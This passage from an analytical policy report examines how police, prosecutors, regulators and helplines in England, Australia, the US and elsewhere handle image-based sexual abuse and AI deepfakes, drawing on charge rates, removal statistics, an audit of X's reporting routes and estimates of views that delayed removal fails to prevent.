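| All other outcomes, including cases still open | 8,593 | 39.2% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows, and Jones does not break it down. It would include cases with no suspect, unfinished investigations and any cautions.

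The most common identifiable reason for a case to be dropped is that the victim does not support a prosecution, which happened in 6,848 cases. The code does not record why. Many victims lose confidence in the police or fear the perpetrator, but others may already have what they wanted, for example if a visit from an officer persuaded a former partner to delete the pictures. A withdrawal is therefore not always a failure, though such outcomes seem unlikely to explain all of these cases.

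Evidence is a problem even when the victim stays involved. Police had a known suspect and a willing victim in 6,464 cases that ended either in a charge or in a failure on evidence. They brought a charge in only 16% of these, even though the offence leaves digital traces. Refuge's caseworkers blame the way police collect evidence. Victims often do not have the images, and police can be slow to take the suspect's devices. Some forces have instead invited the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gives him time to delete everything. In other cases officers took the victim's phone. These accounts come from women whom Refuge supported, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

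Threats make up a smaller share of police records than the surveys would suggest. They were the most common form of abuse in the ten-country survey, but only 21.4% of recorded offences at the 11 forces that could count them. Some women told Refuge that officers had refused to act until someone shared the images, although threatening to share them has been a crime since 2021. When officers refuse to act, they may not record the offence, which would leave it out of these figures. Threats that police do record lead to charges about as often as intimate image offences overall. Eight forces had a charge rate of 5.1% for threats in the year to June 2025, against 4.5% for all intimate image offences across the 25 forces.

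### Whether anonymity is the main obstacle

Police had a suspect in at least 13,312 of the 21,905 offences (61%) and charged someone in 8% of those. Public debate about online abuse often assumes that police fail because they cannot identify the perpetrator. Even if the perpetrator was unknown in every case in the last row of the table, which is very unlikely, anonymity would account for fewer cases than withdrawal and weak evidence together.

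However, this holds only for the cases that police record. A woman whose former partner posts her picture can give the police a name, while Joanne has only an anonymous forum post and a message from a new account. If people in her position tend not to go to the police, police files will mostly show known suspects, however common anonymous abuse is. Police may also record her blackmailer's demand for money as blackmail, which would keep it out of these figures.

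Australian police data fit this explanation but cannot prove it. *Characteristics of image-based sexual abuse recorded by police* (Sullivan and McAlister, 2025) covers 771 people against whom police in two states and two territories took action in 2022–23. Among offenders aged 16 and over, 43% were the victim's current or former partner and 9% were strangers. In sharing cases, 2% were strangers. But the relationship was unknown in 30% of all cases and 39% of sharing cases, and the dataset excludes perpetrators whom police did not identify.

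In the ten-country survey, however, about a quarter of the victims who reported abuse said they did so partly to learn who was responsible, so many people evidently report abuse without knowing who did it. But those reports went to platforms and helplines as well as to police. A better test would be the share of recorded offences that police close with no suspect, and whether that share is rising as AI tools spread. Police forces hold this information, but the Refuge study does not include it.

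The typical recorded case probably involves a former partner and a real photograph, and in such a case seizing the suspect's phone early would help more than unmasking anonymous accounts. The records contain very little about strangers who make sexual deepfakes of people they found online. They also miss most victims who never find out that images of them were taken or made. Sullivan and McAlister cite two earlier surveys in which taking or creating images without consent was more common than sharing them or threatening to share them, and the ten-country survey found secret or unwanted filming about as common as threats. Yet Australian police acted against fewer people for taking or creating images than for sharing them or for threatening to share them.

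The number of cases is also small compared with the amount of abuse. Nearly a quarter of Australian adults in the ten-country survey said they had experienced image-based abuse since turning 18. Police took action against 771 people in a year across jurisdictions that include the two most populous states.

### Cases between minors

A low charge rate is partly deliberate when the suspect is a child. In the Australian data, 86 of the 771 people were aged 10 to 15, and police dealt with 87% of them through a caution, a conference, a penalty notice or something similar. Police charged, arrested or summonsed 93% of the older offenders, but that figure can't be compared with the English charge rate because it excludes reports on which police took no action.

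The children's cases also differed from those of offenders aged 16 and over. Most (88%) involved sharing an image. Girls made up 38 of the 86 children (44%), while women and girls made up 15% of the older group. According to the police, a quarter of the children had also committed another kind of offence that year, compared with three-quarters of the older group.

English law leaves police a great deal of discretion. The Protection of Children Act 1978 bans taking or distributing an indecent image of anyone under 18, so a 15-year-old who sends a nude selfie has technically broken the same law as a classmate who forwards it to the whole year group. *‘We work in the grey around decision making’* (Dhir, 2024) cites research in which 38% of young people in England had sent sexual images. Police could not prosecute all of these young people, and few people would want them to.

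Dhir collected 2019 records from 40 forces in England and Wales and interviewed 18 police officers and staff from three forces, along with eight others such as teachers and youth workers. In the records, most suspects were boys and most victims were girls of the same age. The officers relied heavily on discretion and had their own guidelines for which cases to pursue. Dhir argues that these guidelines rested on sexist ideas and victim-blaming. The interviewees volunteered and came from only three forces, so other forces may work differently. Still, informal rules that vary from officer to officer are one plausible reason outcomes are so uneven.

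The research predates cheap nudify tools. An officer cannot blame a girl for sending a picture when the image is a fake made from her school photograph. But these tools also let a 14-year-old commit a serious offence in under a minute, perhaps as a joke, and it is not obvious that more charges would be the right response.

### How long cases take and what sentences follow

The Australian data give the best figures on speed. When police started legal proceedings, they usually did so within six months of the offence. This was true for 82% of threat offences, 80% of sharing offences and 72% of those that involved taking or creating an image. The figures don't include the wait for a verdict. They also leave out long investigations that ended when the victim gave up, which makes the process look faster than it is for the average person who reports. The English study doesn't report how long cases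 took.

The most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from the Australian state of Victoria, whose Sentencing Advisory Council published *Sentencing image-based sexual abuse offences in Victoria* in 2020. Sentenced cases rose from 25 in 2014–15, when the state's first offences of sharing intimate images and threatening to share them were new, to 91 in 2018–19. The most common sentence for an image offence was a community correction order (27%), which is served under supervision outside prison, followed by imprisonment (22%) and fines (19%). The council considered these sentences low compared with the maximum penalties and the harm that serious cases cause.

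Image offences seldom reach court on their own. More than half of the Victorian cases (54%) were related to family violence. Sullivan and McAlister found that in cases involving threats to share images, police had also acted against 58% of adult and older teenage offenders for other offences, such as assault. Some overlap is to be expected, because such threats are a common way of controlling a partner. But police may also be more willing to act when the victim has been physically injured. If so, police are less likely to act for someone who suffers only image-based abuse than these figures suggest.

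The Victorian study also found that evidence was weak partly because police had limited powers to search for it. The state's image offences were then summary offences, the least serious kind. Low maximum penalties can therefore hinder investigation as well as weaken deterrence. England's new creation offence is also a summary offence, and the main evidence of it will usually be on the suspect's own computer.

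### The first American convictions

The first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act was James Strahler, 37, of Columbus, Ohio. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio announced his guilty plea on 7 April 2026 in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he had sent real and AI-generated nude images to at least six women. He had also sent one woman's colleagues a fake video of her having sex with her father, and had made sexual images of boys from his neighbourhood. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, and had access through it to over 100 web-based models.

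On 8 September 2026 the court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. U.S. Attorney Dominick Gerace credited the new law and said the sentence should serve as a warning, according to the Ohio station WHIO-TV. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, which cites the prosecutors' press release, reports the same sentence.

The new law can account for only a small part of those 15 years. Its maximum sentence is two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, both of which were already crimes. Other courts have imposed long sentences for similar conduct under older laws:

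- A 20-year-old man in Iowa received 15 years in July 2026 for receiving child pornography and 11 counts of cyberstalking, after creating AI images of 13 minors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).
- A Massachusetts man received nine years for stalking more than a dozen women with fake and AI-generated images from 62 accounts, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, announced in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*.

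Prosecutors still use those laws. In June 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia (2026), announced a cyberstalking charge against a New York man over AI-generated nudes. Cyberstalking requires a course of conduct, so the charge suits a long campaign against one person better than a single post. The Act should matter most when someone publishes a fake without ever contacting the victim.

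In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, under the Act (*Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shannon posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of whom were not public figures.

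These few cases are weak evidence of how federal prosecutors would treat an ordinary complaint. The reporter Peter Beck, who reviewed the first three prosecutions for the newsletter Court Watch in July 2026, points out that they involve either very prolific offenders or one who continued after police intervened. He doubts the Act will do as much about a former boyfriend or classmate who makes a few images. Three defendants in 14 months are also too few to show whether the law deters anyone, although a law professor told A&E Crime + Investigation (2026) that the publicity around Strahler would deter people.

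Strahler's case gives a rare full timeline. According to Beck, one of the women went to her local police in about January 2025, and officers questioned Strahler two days later. He admitted sending the messages. Police arrested him on a municipal charge, and he was ordered not to contact her. Three months later one of her colleagues began receiving the images, and the abuse continued despite another warning from police. Police had identified Strahler almost at once, but he was not stopped until federal authorities arrested him in June 2025, about five months after her report. He pleaded guilty after 15 months and was sentenced after 20.

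Strahler's arrest may not have taken the pictures offline. He had uploaded fakes of the woman and her mother to an anonymous website, which stayed up until Dutch authorities closed it in May 2026, 11 months after his federal arrest. The plea announcement and the reports of his sentence don't say whether anyone had removed her pictures before then. English records have the same gap, because a case that ends in a charge counts as a success whether or not the image is still public. Refuge's caseworkers have seen police return a perpetrator's device with the images still on it and only advise him not to share them again.

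Prosecutors can sometimes use the criminal law to remove material directly. In June 2026 American authorities seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, called it the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, 2026). A judge had to find only probable cause that the domains were being used for crimes under the Act, a much lower standard than a conviction requires. One warrant took down far more images than all three prosecutions concerned, but this was possible only because the site existed mainly to publish them. A judge could hardly approve seizing a large social network's domain because one user had posted Joanne's picture there.

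## What regulators' and helplines' records show

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, received 32,133 complaints about intimate images from 2021–22 to December 2025. Over the same period, it issued 22 formal removal notices and sent 10,237 informal notifications, about 465 for every formal notice. These figures come from a table that eSafety released under freedom-of-information law.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July–Dec 2025 |
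|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 4,589 | 9,765 | 7,570 | 6,279 | 3,930 |
| Valid complaints that met the legal threshold | 3,641 | 8,415 | 5,785 | 4,636 | 2,762 |
| Informal notifications sent | 3,478 | 4,547 | 863 | 775 | 574 |
| Formal removal notices issued | 2 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

### Why eSafety issues so few formal notices

The scheme relies on services cooperating with eSafety's first, non-binding message, and those that ignore it risk a formal notice and then a penalty. In a submission to an Australian Senate committee, eSafety (2024) said that informal action had worked in over 80% of instances, without the need for formal notices. It also said that more than half of the reports it received concerned threats to share an image, where there is often nothing online to remove.

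Of eSafety's 22 formal removal notices, 12 went to hosting companies, eight to the services where the image appeared and two to the people who posted it. A host may be the only business eSafety can find behind an anonymous site. eSafety issued no formal warnings for ignoring a removal notice, so either all 22 recipients complied or it handled any failures another way.

In the second half of 2025, eSafety also sent its first eight "service provider notifications" about intimate images. These are written notices under the Online Safety Act that identify an image and state that the person shown did not consent. A service faces no penalty for ignoring one, but eSafety considers the response when deciding what to do next. It can also publicly name a service if such images appeared there at least twice in a year in breach of the service's own terms. For cyberbullying and adult cyber-abuse, eSafety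 now uses these notifications more than informal messages, after a tribunal ruled in the Baumgarten case that one informal alert amounted to a formal notice.

Most of the 10,237 informal notifications were probably not requests to remove an image. eSafety says it sent only 1,961 removal requests between August 2018 and June 2023, along with 9,520 reports about the behaviour of particular users. The freedom-of-information table lists 8,025 informal notifications in the last two of those years alone. If both records count in the same way, at least 6,000 of those 8,025 were not removal requests. Most likely, they were reports about blackmailers' accounts.

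Notifications fell by 81% in 2023–24, while qualifying complaints fell by only 31%. The difference may be because eSafety began sending, or counting, far fewer reports about accounts. Without a breakdown of the notifications, their fall is poor evidence that eSafety was doing less to remove images.

### Three success rates

eSafety has published three success rates for the scheme. One is in its summary of the first five years. Another is in ACMA and eSafety's *Annual report 2024–25*, which eSafety shares with the communications authority that supplies its staff. The latest is in a July 2026 statement by eSafety about sexual extortion.

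| Source | Success rate | What counts as success | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety, 2018–23 | 89.9% | All or some of the material removed | 1,961 removal requests |
| ACMA and eSafety, 2024–25 | 96.2% | Outcomes including removal, a remedial direction or a referral to police | Cases where action was finalised; number not given |
| eSafety, July 2026 | 98% | "Getting it down" | Not given |

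The definition of success changed each time, so the rise from 89.9% to 98% does not show that removal improved. The 2018–23 rate is the most informative because it counts only removal and is given with the number of requests. Even so, a service that deleted one of Joanne's pictures and left another online would count as a success.

The 2024–25 rate is harder to interpret. Suppose the social network deletes Joanne's picture, the forum ignores eSafety, and eSafety refers the blackmailer to the police. eSafety would record one success and one failure if it counted requests, but it could record one success if it counted cases, even though anyone can still find the picture on the forum. The rate also leaves out unfinished cases, which may include the most difficult ones.

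eSafety could publish more detail. For cyberbullying of children, the same annual report gives both numbers behind its success rate: 766 of the 848 complaints in which eSafety contacted a platform. The equivalent for intimate images would be the number of images or web addresses that eSafety asked services to remove, and how many were gone a week later. The 98% figure may well be accurate, but nobody outside eSafety can check it from the statement.

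eSafety's records also disagree with each other in places. In the annual report, eSafety writes that it "did not need to issue formal notices" about intimate images in 2024–25. A table at the back of the same report lists one notice to a hosting company, and so does the freedom-of-information table. Two separate counts agree, so the correct number is almost certainly one, and the sentence in the text is a loose summary.

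The counts of informal notifications are harder to reconcile. For intimate images in 2024–25, the annual report gives 422 and the freedom-of-information table gives 775. The two sources match for cyberbullying (806) and adult cyber-abuse (219), so the difference is specific to intimate images. One count might include reports about accounts and the other exclude them, but eSafety does not explain the gap in either document.

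The annual report also understates how far complaints fell. It describes a 9% drop in 2024–25, from 7,270 to 6,596. The 2024–25 figure matches the freedom-of-information table's total for all complaints and objection notices, including invalid ones, but the previous year's figure is within ten of the total for valid ones only. The drop is 16% if invalid ones are counted in both years and 18% if they are excluded from both. In the second half of 2025, however, complaints were about 25% above the average half-year of 2024–25.

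### Complaints with nothing to remove

*Regulating Image-Based Abuse* (Burton, Minihan and colleagues, 2025) examines the scheme's first five years. All of the researchers worked for eSafety, so they had access to the records, but the regulator was assessing itself. The number of reports a year rose from 849 in 2018–19 to 9,060 in 2022–23. Reports of sexual extortion rose from 432 to 6,187, which accounts for 70% of the growth. Burton and colleagues call this rise "unanticipated".

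Child sexual exploitation accounts for another 16% of the growth. The remaining reports, which include former partners sharing pictures, roughly quadrupled, from 356 to 1,466. The scheme would therefore have received many more reports even without the rise in extortion, though greater public awareness of eSafety probably explains part of the increase.

In 2024–25, the most common type of complaint to eSafety involved no public image for a service to remove. eSafety classed 2,852 complaints (48.2%) as sexual extortion in which the blackmailer had threatened to share an image. A blackmailer had posted an image in only 35 complaints. These figures don't show that blackmailers rarely carry out their threats, because people tend to report while the threat is still pending.

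eSafety can still report the blackmailer's account. In the first five years, 80% of its reports about users led the service to remove the account. That may stop the messages for a while, but the blackmailer keeps the image and can open another account within minutes. A success rate for account removal therefore can't stand in for one about images, and a scheme that mainly handles extortion could score well without taking many pictures offline.

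The complaints also differ by sex. Men made 78.2% of the extortion reports in the first five years, while women more often reported other forms of abuse, such as sharing by someone they knew. In practice, eSafety runs both an emergency line for blackmail, used mostly by young men, and a service that removes images, probably mostly of women. A single success rate covering both services is therefore not much use to either group.

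Sexual deepfakes hardly appear in the records. In 2024–25, eSafety classed 52 complaints as digitally altered intimate images and 33 as intimate content that appeared to depict someone, together about 1.4% of valid complaints. Some deepfakes could have been counted under broader categories such as "posted online" (472 complaints). Still, these numbers are very small given that 7% of adults in the RMIT survey reported AI-generated abuse. eSafety's success rates therefore mostly describe what happens to real photographs.

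### What a helpline achieves without legal powers

Staff at Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline report images to services on behalf of adult victims and repeat their requests, but they cannot fine anyone or order a service to act. According to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, staff reported 20,841 images for people who first contacted the helpline in 2025, and another 4,165 for people with older cases. Services had removed over 94% of them by the time of writing. Mortimer heads support services at SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, so this is also a self-assessment.

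The denominator includes only images that staff reported, so it leaves out copies they could not find or had no way to report. A copy in a private chat, for example, may never be counted. Private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6% of the places where clients said someone had shared their images. General pornography sites were the most common single location, at 26.8%.

A removal rate per image also looks better than a rate per person would. Women who contacted the helpline had an average of 10.9 images reported. If each image had an independent 94% chance of removal, only about half of women with 11 images would have them all removed. The actual share of women with nothing left online is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster on the same uncooperative sites, but it must be lower than 94% if several images per person is typical. A victim would most want to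 know this share. Mortimer acknowledges that any image left online continues to cause distress.

The split between men and women is even sharper than in Australia. Women made up 43.1% of the people who contacted the helpline directly and men 36.8%, yet 98.9% of the images staff reported were of women. More than half of the men wanted help with sexual extortion. Extortion cases fell slightly, from 1,163 in 2024 to 1,059 in 2025, while eSafety says reports in Australia are still rising. Mortimer hopes awareness campaigns explain the British fall, but the helpline has no data to test this.

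The helpline recorded only 63 reports of people sharing synthetic sexual images in 2025, up from 58. These reports made up about 1.4% of direct contacts. Mortimer thinks the true number is much higher and that many victims do not know the images exist.

Expert help probably accounts for some of the helpline's success. Huber and Ward (2025), in *Non-consensual intimate image distribution*, found that removal depends partly on knowing how to deal with different types of site. Ward used to work at the helpline. According to the University of Liverpool's *Gaps in Online Safety Act need addressing to protect ‘revenge porn’ victim-survivors*, the study used a random sample of 200 of the more than 2,600 cases the helpline handled between 2015 and early 2022. The largest social networks hosted the biggest share of the images. Others were on pornography sites, message boards, file-sharing sites, escort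 sites and dedicated "revenge porn" sites.

So Joanne could not expect a 94% removal rate if she filled in the forms herself. She might not know that a file-sharing site has a separate address for legal complaints, or which details a moderator needs. Huber and Ward also warned that British regulation could miss small, high-risk sites if it concentrated on services with the most users. Ofcom's hash-matching measure closes part of this gap, but it still doesn't cover a small message board.

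### Whether the threat of penalties makes a difference

eSafety's low use of formal notices has two possible explanations. Services may comply because they know what could follow, in which case the formal powers work even when nobody uses them. Or they may remove intimate images because their own rules already ban them, in which case they would do much the same without the powers.

The helpline's record fits the second explanation better. From 2015 to 2025 its staff reported more than 450,000 images, and services removed over 90% of them. For most of that time Britain had no regulator that could punish a service for leaving an intimate image up. The helpline counts images and eSafety counted requests, so their removal rates are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that eSafety did much better.

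Services are less willing to cooperate on adult cyber-abuse than on image-based abuse, even though eSafety can issue binding removal notices for both. In 2024–25 it sent 44 service provider notifications about adult cyber-abuse that met the legal threshold, and only 66% led to voluntary removal. The sample is small, and eSafety may have used these notifications for more difficult cases. But services would plausibly resist more when the material is a hostile post rather than a nude photograph. A moderator can usually recognise a nude at a glance, whereas judging whether a post was meant to cause serious harm takes context and may mean removing an opinion. eSafety also blames cuts to safety teams and policies at some overseas platforms.

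Since 2021–22, 86% of valid complaints about intimate images have met the legal threshold, compared with 5% of those about adult cyber-abuse. But eSafety has issued 22 formal removal notices under each scheme. It has used its formal powers about 39 times as often per qualifying complaint for cyber-abuse as for intimate images.

Some evidence, however, suggests that legal pressure may help. The helpline's removal rate for the year's cases was 90.9% in SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline 2024 Annual Report* and over 94% a year later. Ofcom was first able to enforce duties on illegal content in March 2025, which may have contributed to the rise. A change in the mix of sites or more experienced staff could also explain it, and one year's rise of three or four percentage points is not enough to identify the cause.

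Formal powers should matter most when a service refuses an informal request, but eSafety's records suggest that it often did not follow a failed request with a formal notice. Around 198 of its 1,961 removal requests in the first five years removed nothing. By June 2023 it had issued only 17 removal notices under the Online Safety Act 2021, though it may have issued others under an earlier law. According to eSafety's Senate submission, many of the sites that fail to act have no contact point and hide where their servers are, so there may be nobody to send a notice to.

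In those cases eSafety asks search engines to stop listing the image. It has no specific power to order this for intimate images, but says its informal requests have worked well. If a request succeeds, Joanne's employer would be less likely to find the forum page by searching for her name, though anyone with the link could still open it.

### Deletion services and hashes in Asia and worldwide

South Korea has a government centre that asks websites to delete images on victims' behalf. Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sex Crimes* reports that the centre helped 10,637 people in 2025 and handled 318,020 deletion support cases, 5.9% more than the year before. That is about 30 cases per person, nearly three times the number of images per woman at the British helpline. Some of the difference may come from what each service counts, but the difference also suggests that the Korean centre keeps searching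 for new copies after the first complaint.

The Korean total measures the centre's work, since a deletion request does not always lead to deletion. Police figures also measure work done. Financial News reports that during one crackdown, Korean police asked the country's content regulator to delete or block 36,135 illegal videos. Blocking a site stops most people in South Korea from seeing a video but leaves it available elsewhere.

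The centre's staff used to search for each video by hand. According to Asia Business Daily's *Digital Sexual Crime Materials Automatically Detected and Reported 24/7 by AI*, the government is automating deletion requests to about 20,000 websites and expects processing to take less than a minute per case. That estimate covers only the centre's work, and a website could take weeks to respond. Automation would still help a victim with hundreds of copies online, because staff could spend their time on the sites that refuse.

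The figures for StopNCII, the hashing tool, are also large, but it is hard to tell from them what the tool achieved. The Revenge Porn Helpline's *#NotYoursToView*, a campaign page, states that more than 182,000 adults around the world had opened cases since 2021. Other services refer people to the tool, and the British helpline did so in 22.5% of its cases in 2025. A government centre in Taiwan told 47% of the people who consulted it that year about StopNCII, according to *性影像處理中心案件處理分析*, the Ministry of Health and Welfare's analysis of the centre's cases. The ministry put the share at 61.4% for the first half of 2026.

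A case means someone created a hash, perhaps as a precaution, and the image may never have been posted. To judge the tool, researchers would need to know how many attempted uploads each participating service blocked, and how many of those blocks were based on wrong matches.

### Who publishes removal times

Few of these bodies publish removal times, the obvious measure of a regime that promises speed. eSafety prefers informal requests to formal notices, but its guidance gives no removal times to support that preference. Its performance target for intimate images is successful action in 80% of complaints, with no deadline. Mortimer's report on the British helpline gives no removal times either.

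eSafety does measure speed elsewhere. For the most serious illegal content, chiefly child sexual abuse material, it aims to finish 90% of investigations within two business days. In 2024–25 it finished more than 97.5% of 6,743 on time. Finishing an investigation can mean passing the case to a hotline in another country, so even this is not a removal time. But it shows that eSafety could report how long complaints about intimate images take.

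The EU goes furthest in requiring such data. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, online services, except small ones, must report at least once a year on the orders they receive from national authorities, sorted by country and type of illegal content. They must include the median time they took to carry out the orders. Companies that host users' content must also publish the median time they took to act on notices like the one Joanne would probably send.

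National coordinators must report the number, subject and results of DSA orders issued by authorities in their country. A country may have few orders about intimate images because it has little abuse or because none of its authorities has the power to issue one. Trusted flaggers must publish their notices by company, type of content and result, so a reader could compare how often two social networks act on the same helpline's reports. eSafety's totals don't allow that comparison.

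Median removal times can obscure long delays. If a platform removes 60 of 100 images within a day and the other 40 after two months, its median is less than a day. A victim would learn more from the share of images still online after 48 hours. The median also leaves out any delay before the platform received the order or notice.

British ministers have promised regulations on publishing takedown times but have not yet made them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require American platforms to publish anything about the requests they receive. Complaints to the FTC are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because a thousand complaints could come from two thousand removal requests or from a million.

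## What independent tests of removal show

Outsiders can measure removal without a service's help by posting test images, reporting them and timing the response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, did this on X with 50 posts of AI-generated nudes of invented women. They reported 25 posts as copyright infringement, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. The other 25, reported as non-consensual nudity, were all still online three weeks later.

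### How the X audit worked

The researchers generated five pictures and ran them through facial recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, using the same pornographic hashtags. They then waited at least ten days, partly to see whether X would remove anything by itself, and it did not.

The researchers posed as the women in the pictures and reported five accounts' posts through X's copyright form and the other five accounts' posts through its form for non-consensual nudity. Every report said that the woman did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately. The copyright reports also said that she owned the photo.

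| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Time from report to removal | About 13 to 25 hours (average 20.3) | None removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The same five pictures appeared in both groups, so their content cannot explain the gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The 50 posts amount to fewer than 50 independent tests, because X removed all the reported copies of a given woman's picture within minutes of each other, apparently as a batch. But even if each account counts as only one test, a random split of the ten accounts would have a 1 in 252 chance of putting all five successes in the copyright group.

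### Whether the legal duty made the difference

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a service that ignores a valid copyright notice can be liable for the infringement. In 2024 no federal law required X to act on a report of non-consensual nudity, although X's own rules banned it. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead author as saying, "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

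The audit is good evidence for this on X, but the two routes differed in more than their legal backing. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. The final copyright reports were also more detailed, because X had asked for more information after a brief copyright message in a trial run. The nudity form required official identification, which the audit could not provide because the woman was invented. A real victim with a passport might have done better. But X did not respond to any of the 25 nudity reports, even to ask for more information.

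X also receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year and may have a better process for handling them. That process probably exists because of copyright law. If so, a new legal duty might take a while to have the same effect, because a company has to hire and train people before it can meet a deadline.

The result is hard to reconcile with the Revenge Porn Helpline's removal rate of over 90%, achieved mostly without legal threats. X may be worse at removal than other services. The helpline's expertise and repeated requests may also help explain the difference, since the researchers reported each post only once, from accounts with no history.

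Joanne could not easily use the copyright route. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so she would have to persuade the club's photographer to complain. X also passes the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, which would be dangerous for a victim of stalking or blackmail. X removed 25 posts after copyright complaints from people who do not exist, so the speed of this route does not show that X checked the claims carefully.

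The audit covered only one platform, and all five pictures showed young white women. The posts averaged about eight views each in three weeks, and X might have acted sooner on a picture that thousands of people had seen. Most importantly, the researchers ran the test before the American 48-hour rule took effect.

### Reporting forms under the new rule

X now has a separate form for TAKE IT DOWN Act requests, and people can use it without an account. X promises on its help page, *US Take It Down Act*, to remove content within 48 hours of a valid request. Repeating the audit with this form could show whether a legal duty changes what X does, but nobody appears to have published such a test for X or any other platform.

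One obstacle to independent tests is the good-faith statement in each removal request, which a researcher could not honestly sign for an invented woman. Researchers could instead measure how long platforms take to act on real requests, with victims' permission. Platforms could also release the data, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged in May 2026.

The closest thing to a test so far is a check of reporting forms by Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Its staff looked for a way to report sexual deepfakes on 16 large apps and platforms, three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the legal deadline of 19 May, they had found one on all of them except Apple's App Store, which had only a general "pornography" option for reporting an app. It is debatable whether the Act covers app stores, since their main purpose is not to host users' posts.

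The forms were sometimes hard to find. Bluesky listed sexual deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to offer no way to report them without an account. Snap's app had options for leaked nudes but none specifically for deepfakes. Ads for paid removal services can also push the official forms down in web search results, according to a Cornell Tech student's review cited by Indicator.

This check shows that most large platforms met the simplest requirement on time. It did not test removal. X would have passed a similar check in 2024, when it had a form for non-consensual nudity but acted on none of the 25 reports. The 16 services also did not include 4chan or any site that specialises in sexual deepfakes, where victims probably have more trouble getting a response.

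### What stays in search results

The October 2026 audit of the European Parliament by Shultz and colleagues gives some idea of how often search results outlast the pictures they led to. In late September they used Google to search for all 720 members' names on 200 sites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They linked 46 women and four men to this material. The table breaks down what they found. Its rows total more than 50 because one member can appear in several.

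| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A live manipulated image | 8 |
| A gateway page, with a link to a nudify tool beside the member's portrait or biography | 22 |
| Another live page about the member, such as a forum request for a deepfake | 11 |
| A search result for content that is no longer findable | 37 |
| A search result for a site that authorities had closed | 26 |

About one in six women in the Parliament (50 members) had some link to this material, but only around 3% (eight members) had a live manipulated image. Forty-six of the 50 had at least one leftover search result. Some of these results may never have led to a picture of the member, because sites also use politicians' names to attract visitors. The true number with a live image is probably higher than eight, since the search could not find images in private groups, on pages that Google had not indexed or in posts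 that did not name the member.

The audit cannot provide a removal rate because Shultz and colleagues did not report any of the pages. The eight live images may have been online only because nobody had asked for their removal. The most useful evidence on removal comes from the closed sites. More than three months after CFAKE was seized, Google still showed results from it for ten members. If the same happened to the forum in Joanne's case, an employer who searched for her could still see her name beside that of a deepfake site, even though the link no longer worked.

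### What a day's delay costs

The value of fast removal depends on how quickly people stop looking at a picture. Suppose the number of new views halves every *h* hours. Removing the picture *t* hours after posting then prevents a share 2^(−*t*/*h*) of all the views it would eventually have received. If views halve every 24 hours, removal after 24 hours prevents 50% of views and removal after 48 hours prevents 25%. If they halve every 6 hours, the figures are about 6% and 0.4%.

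Two measured patterns fall between these examples. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of more than two million Facebook posts from US news sources, found that 90% of engagement, such as likes and comments, came within 30 hours. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found that views accumulated more slowly, with the median item taking about three days to reach 95% of its views. The table approximates both patterns as a steady halving.

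| Pattern | Halving time | Prevented by removal at 24 hours | Prevented by removal at 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow illustration | 24 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 95% of views in three days | About 17 hours | 37% | 14% |
| 90% of engagement in 30 hours | About 9 hours | 16% | 3% |
| Fast illustration | 6 hours | 6% | 0.4% |

Posts on Twitter (now X) faded even faster. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, found that the median post received half of its first day's views in about 80 minutes. Over the next two days, about two-thirds of posts gained no more than another 10%. But about one in twenty gained more than 50%, and a sexual deepfake that people share could easily be among them.

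*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) estimated that removing posts by news providers from Facebook prevented only 24–30% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. Most of the removed posts were spam, according to Northeastern University (2025), so the figure may not apply to intimate images.

None of these studies measured views of sexual images, and material on a pornography site or forum probably keeps drawing views for longer than a post in a feed, because people find it by searching. YouTube may be a better comparison. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites an estimate that a YouTube video takes 8.8 days to reach half of its engagement. At that rate, removal after 24 hours would prevent about 92% of views, and removal after 48 hours about 85%.

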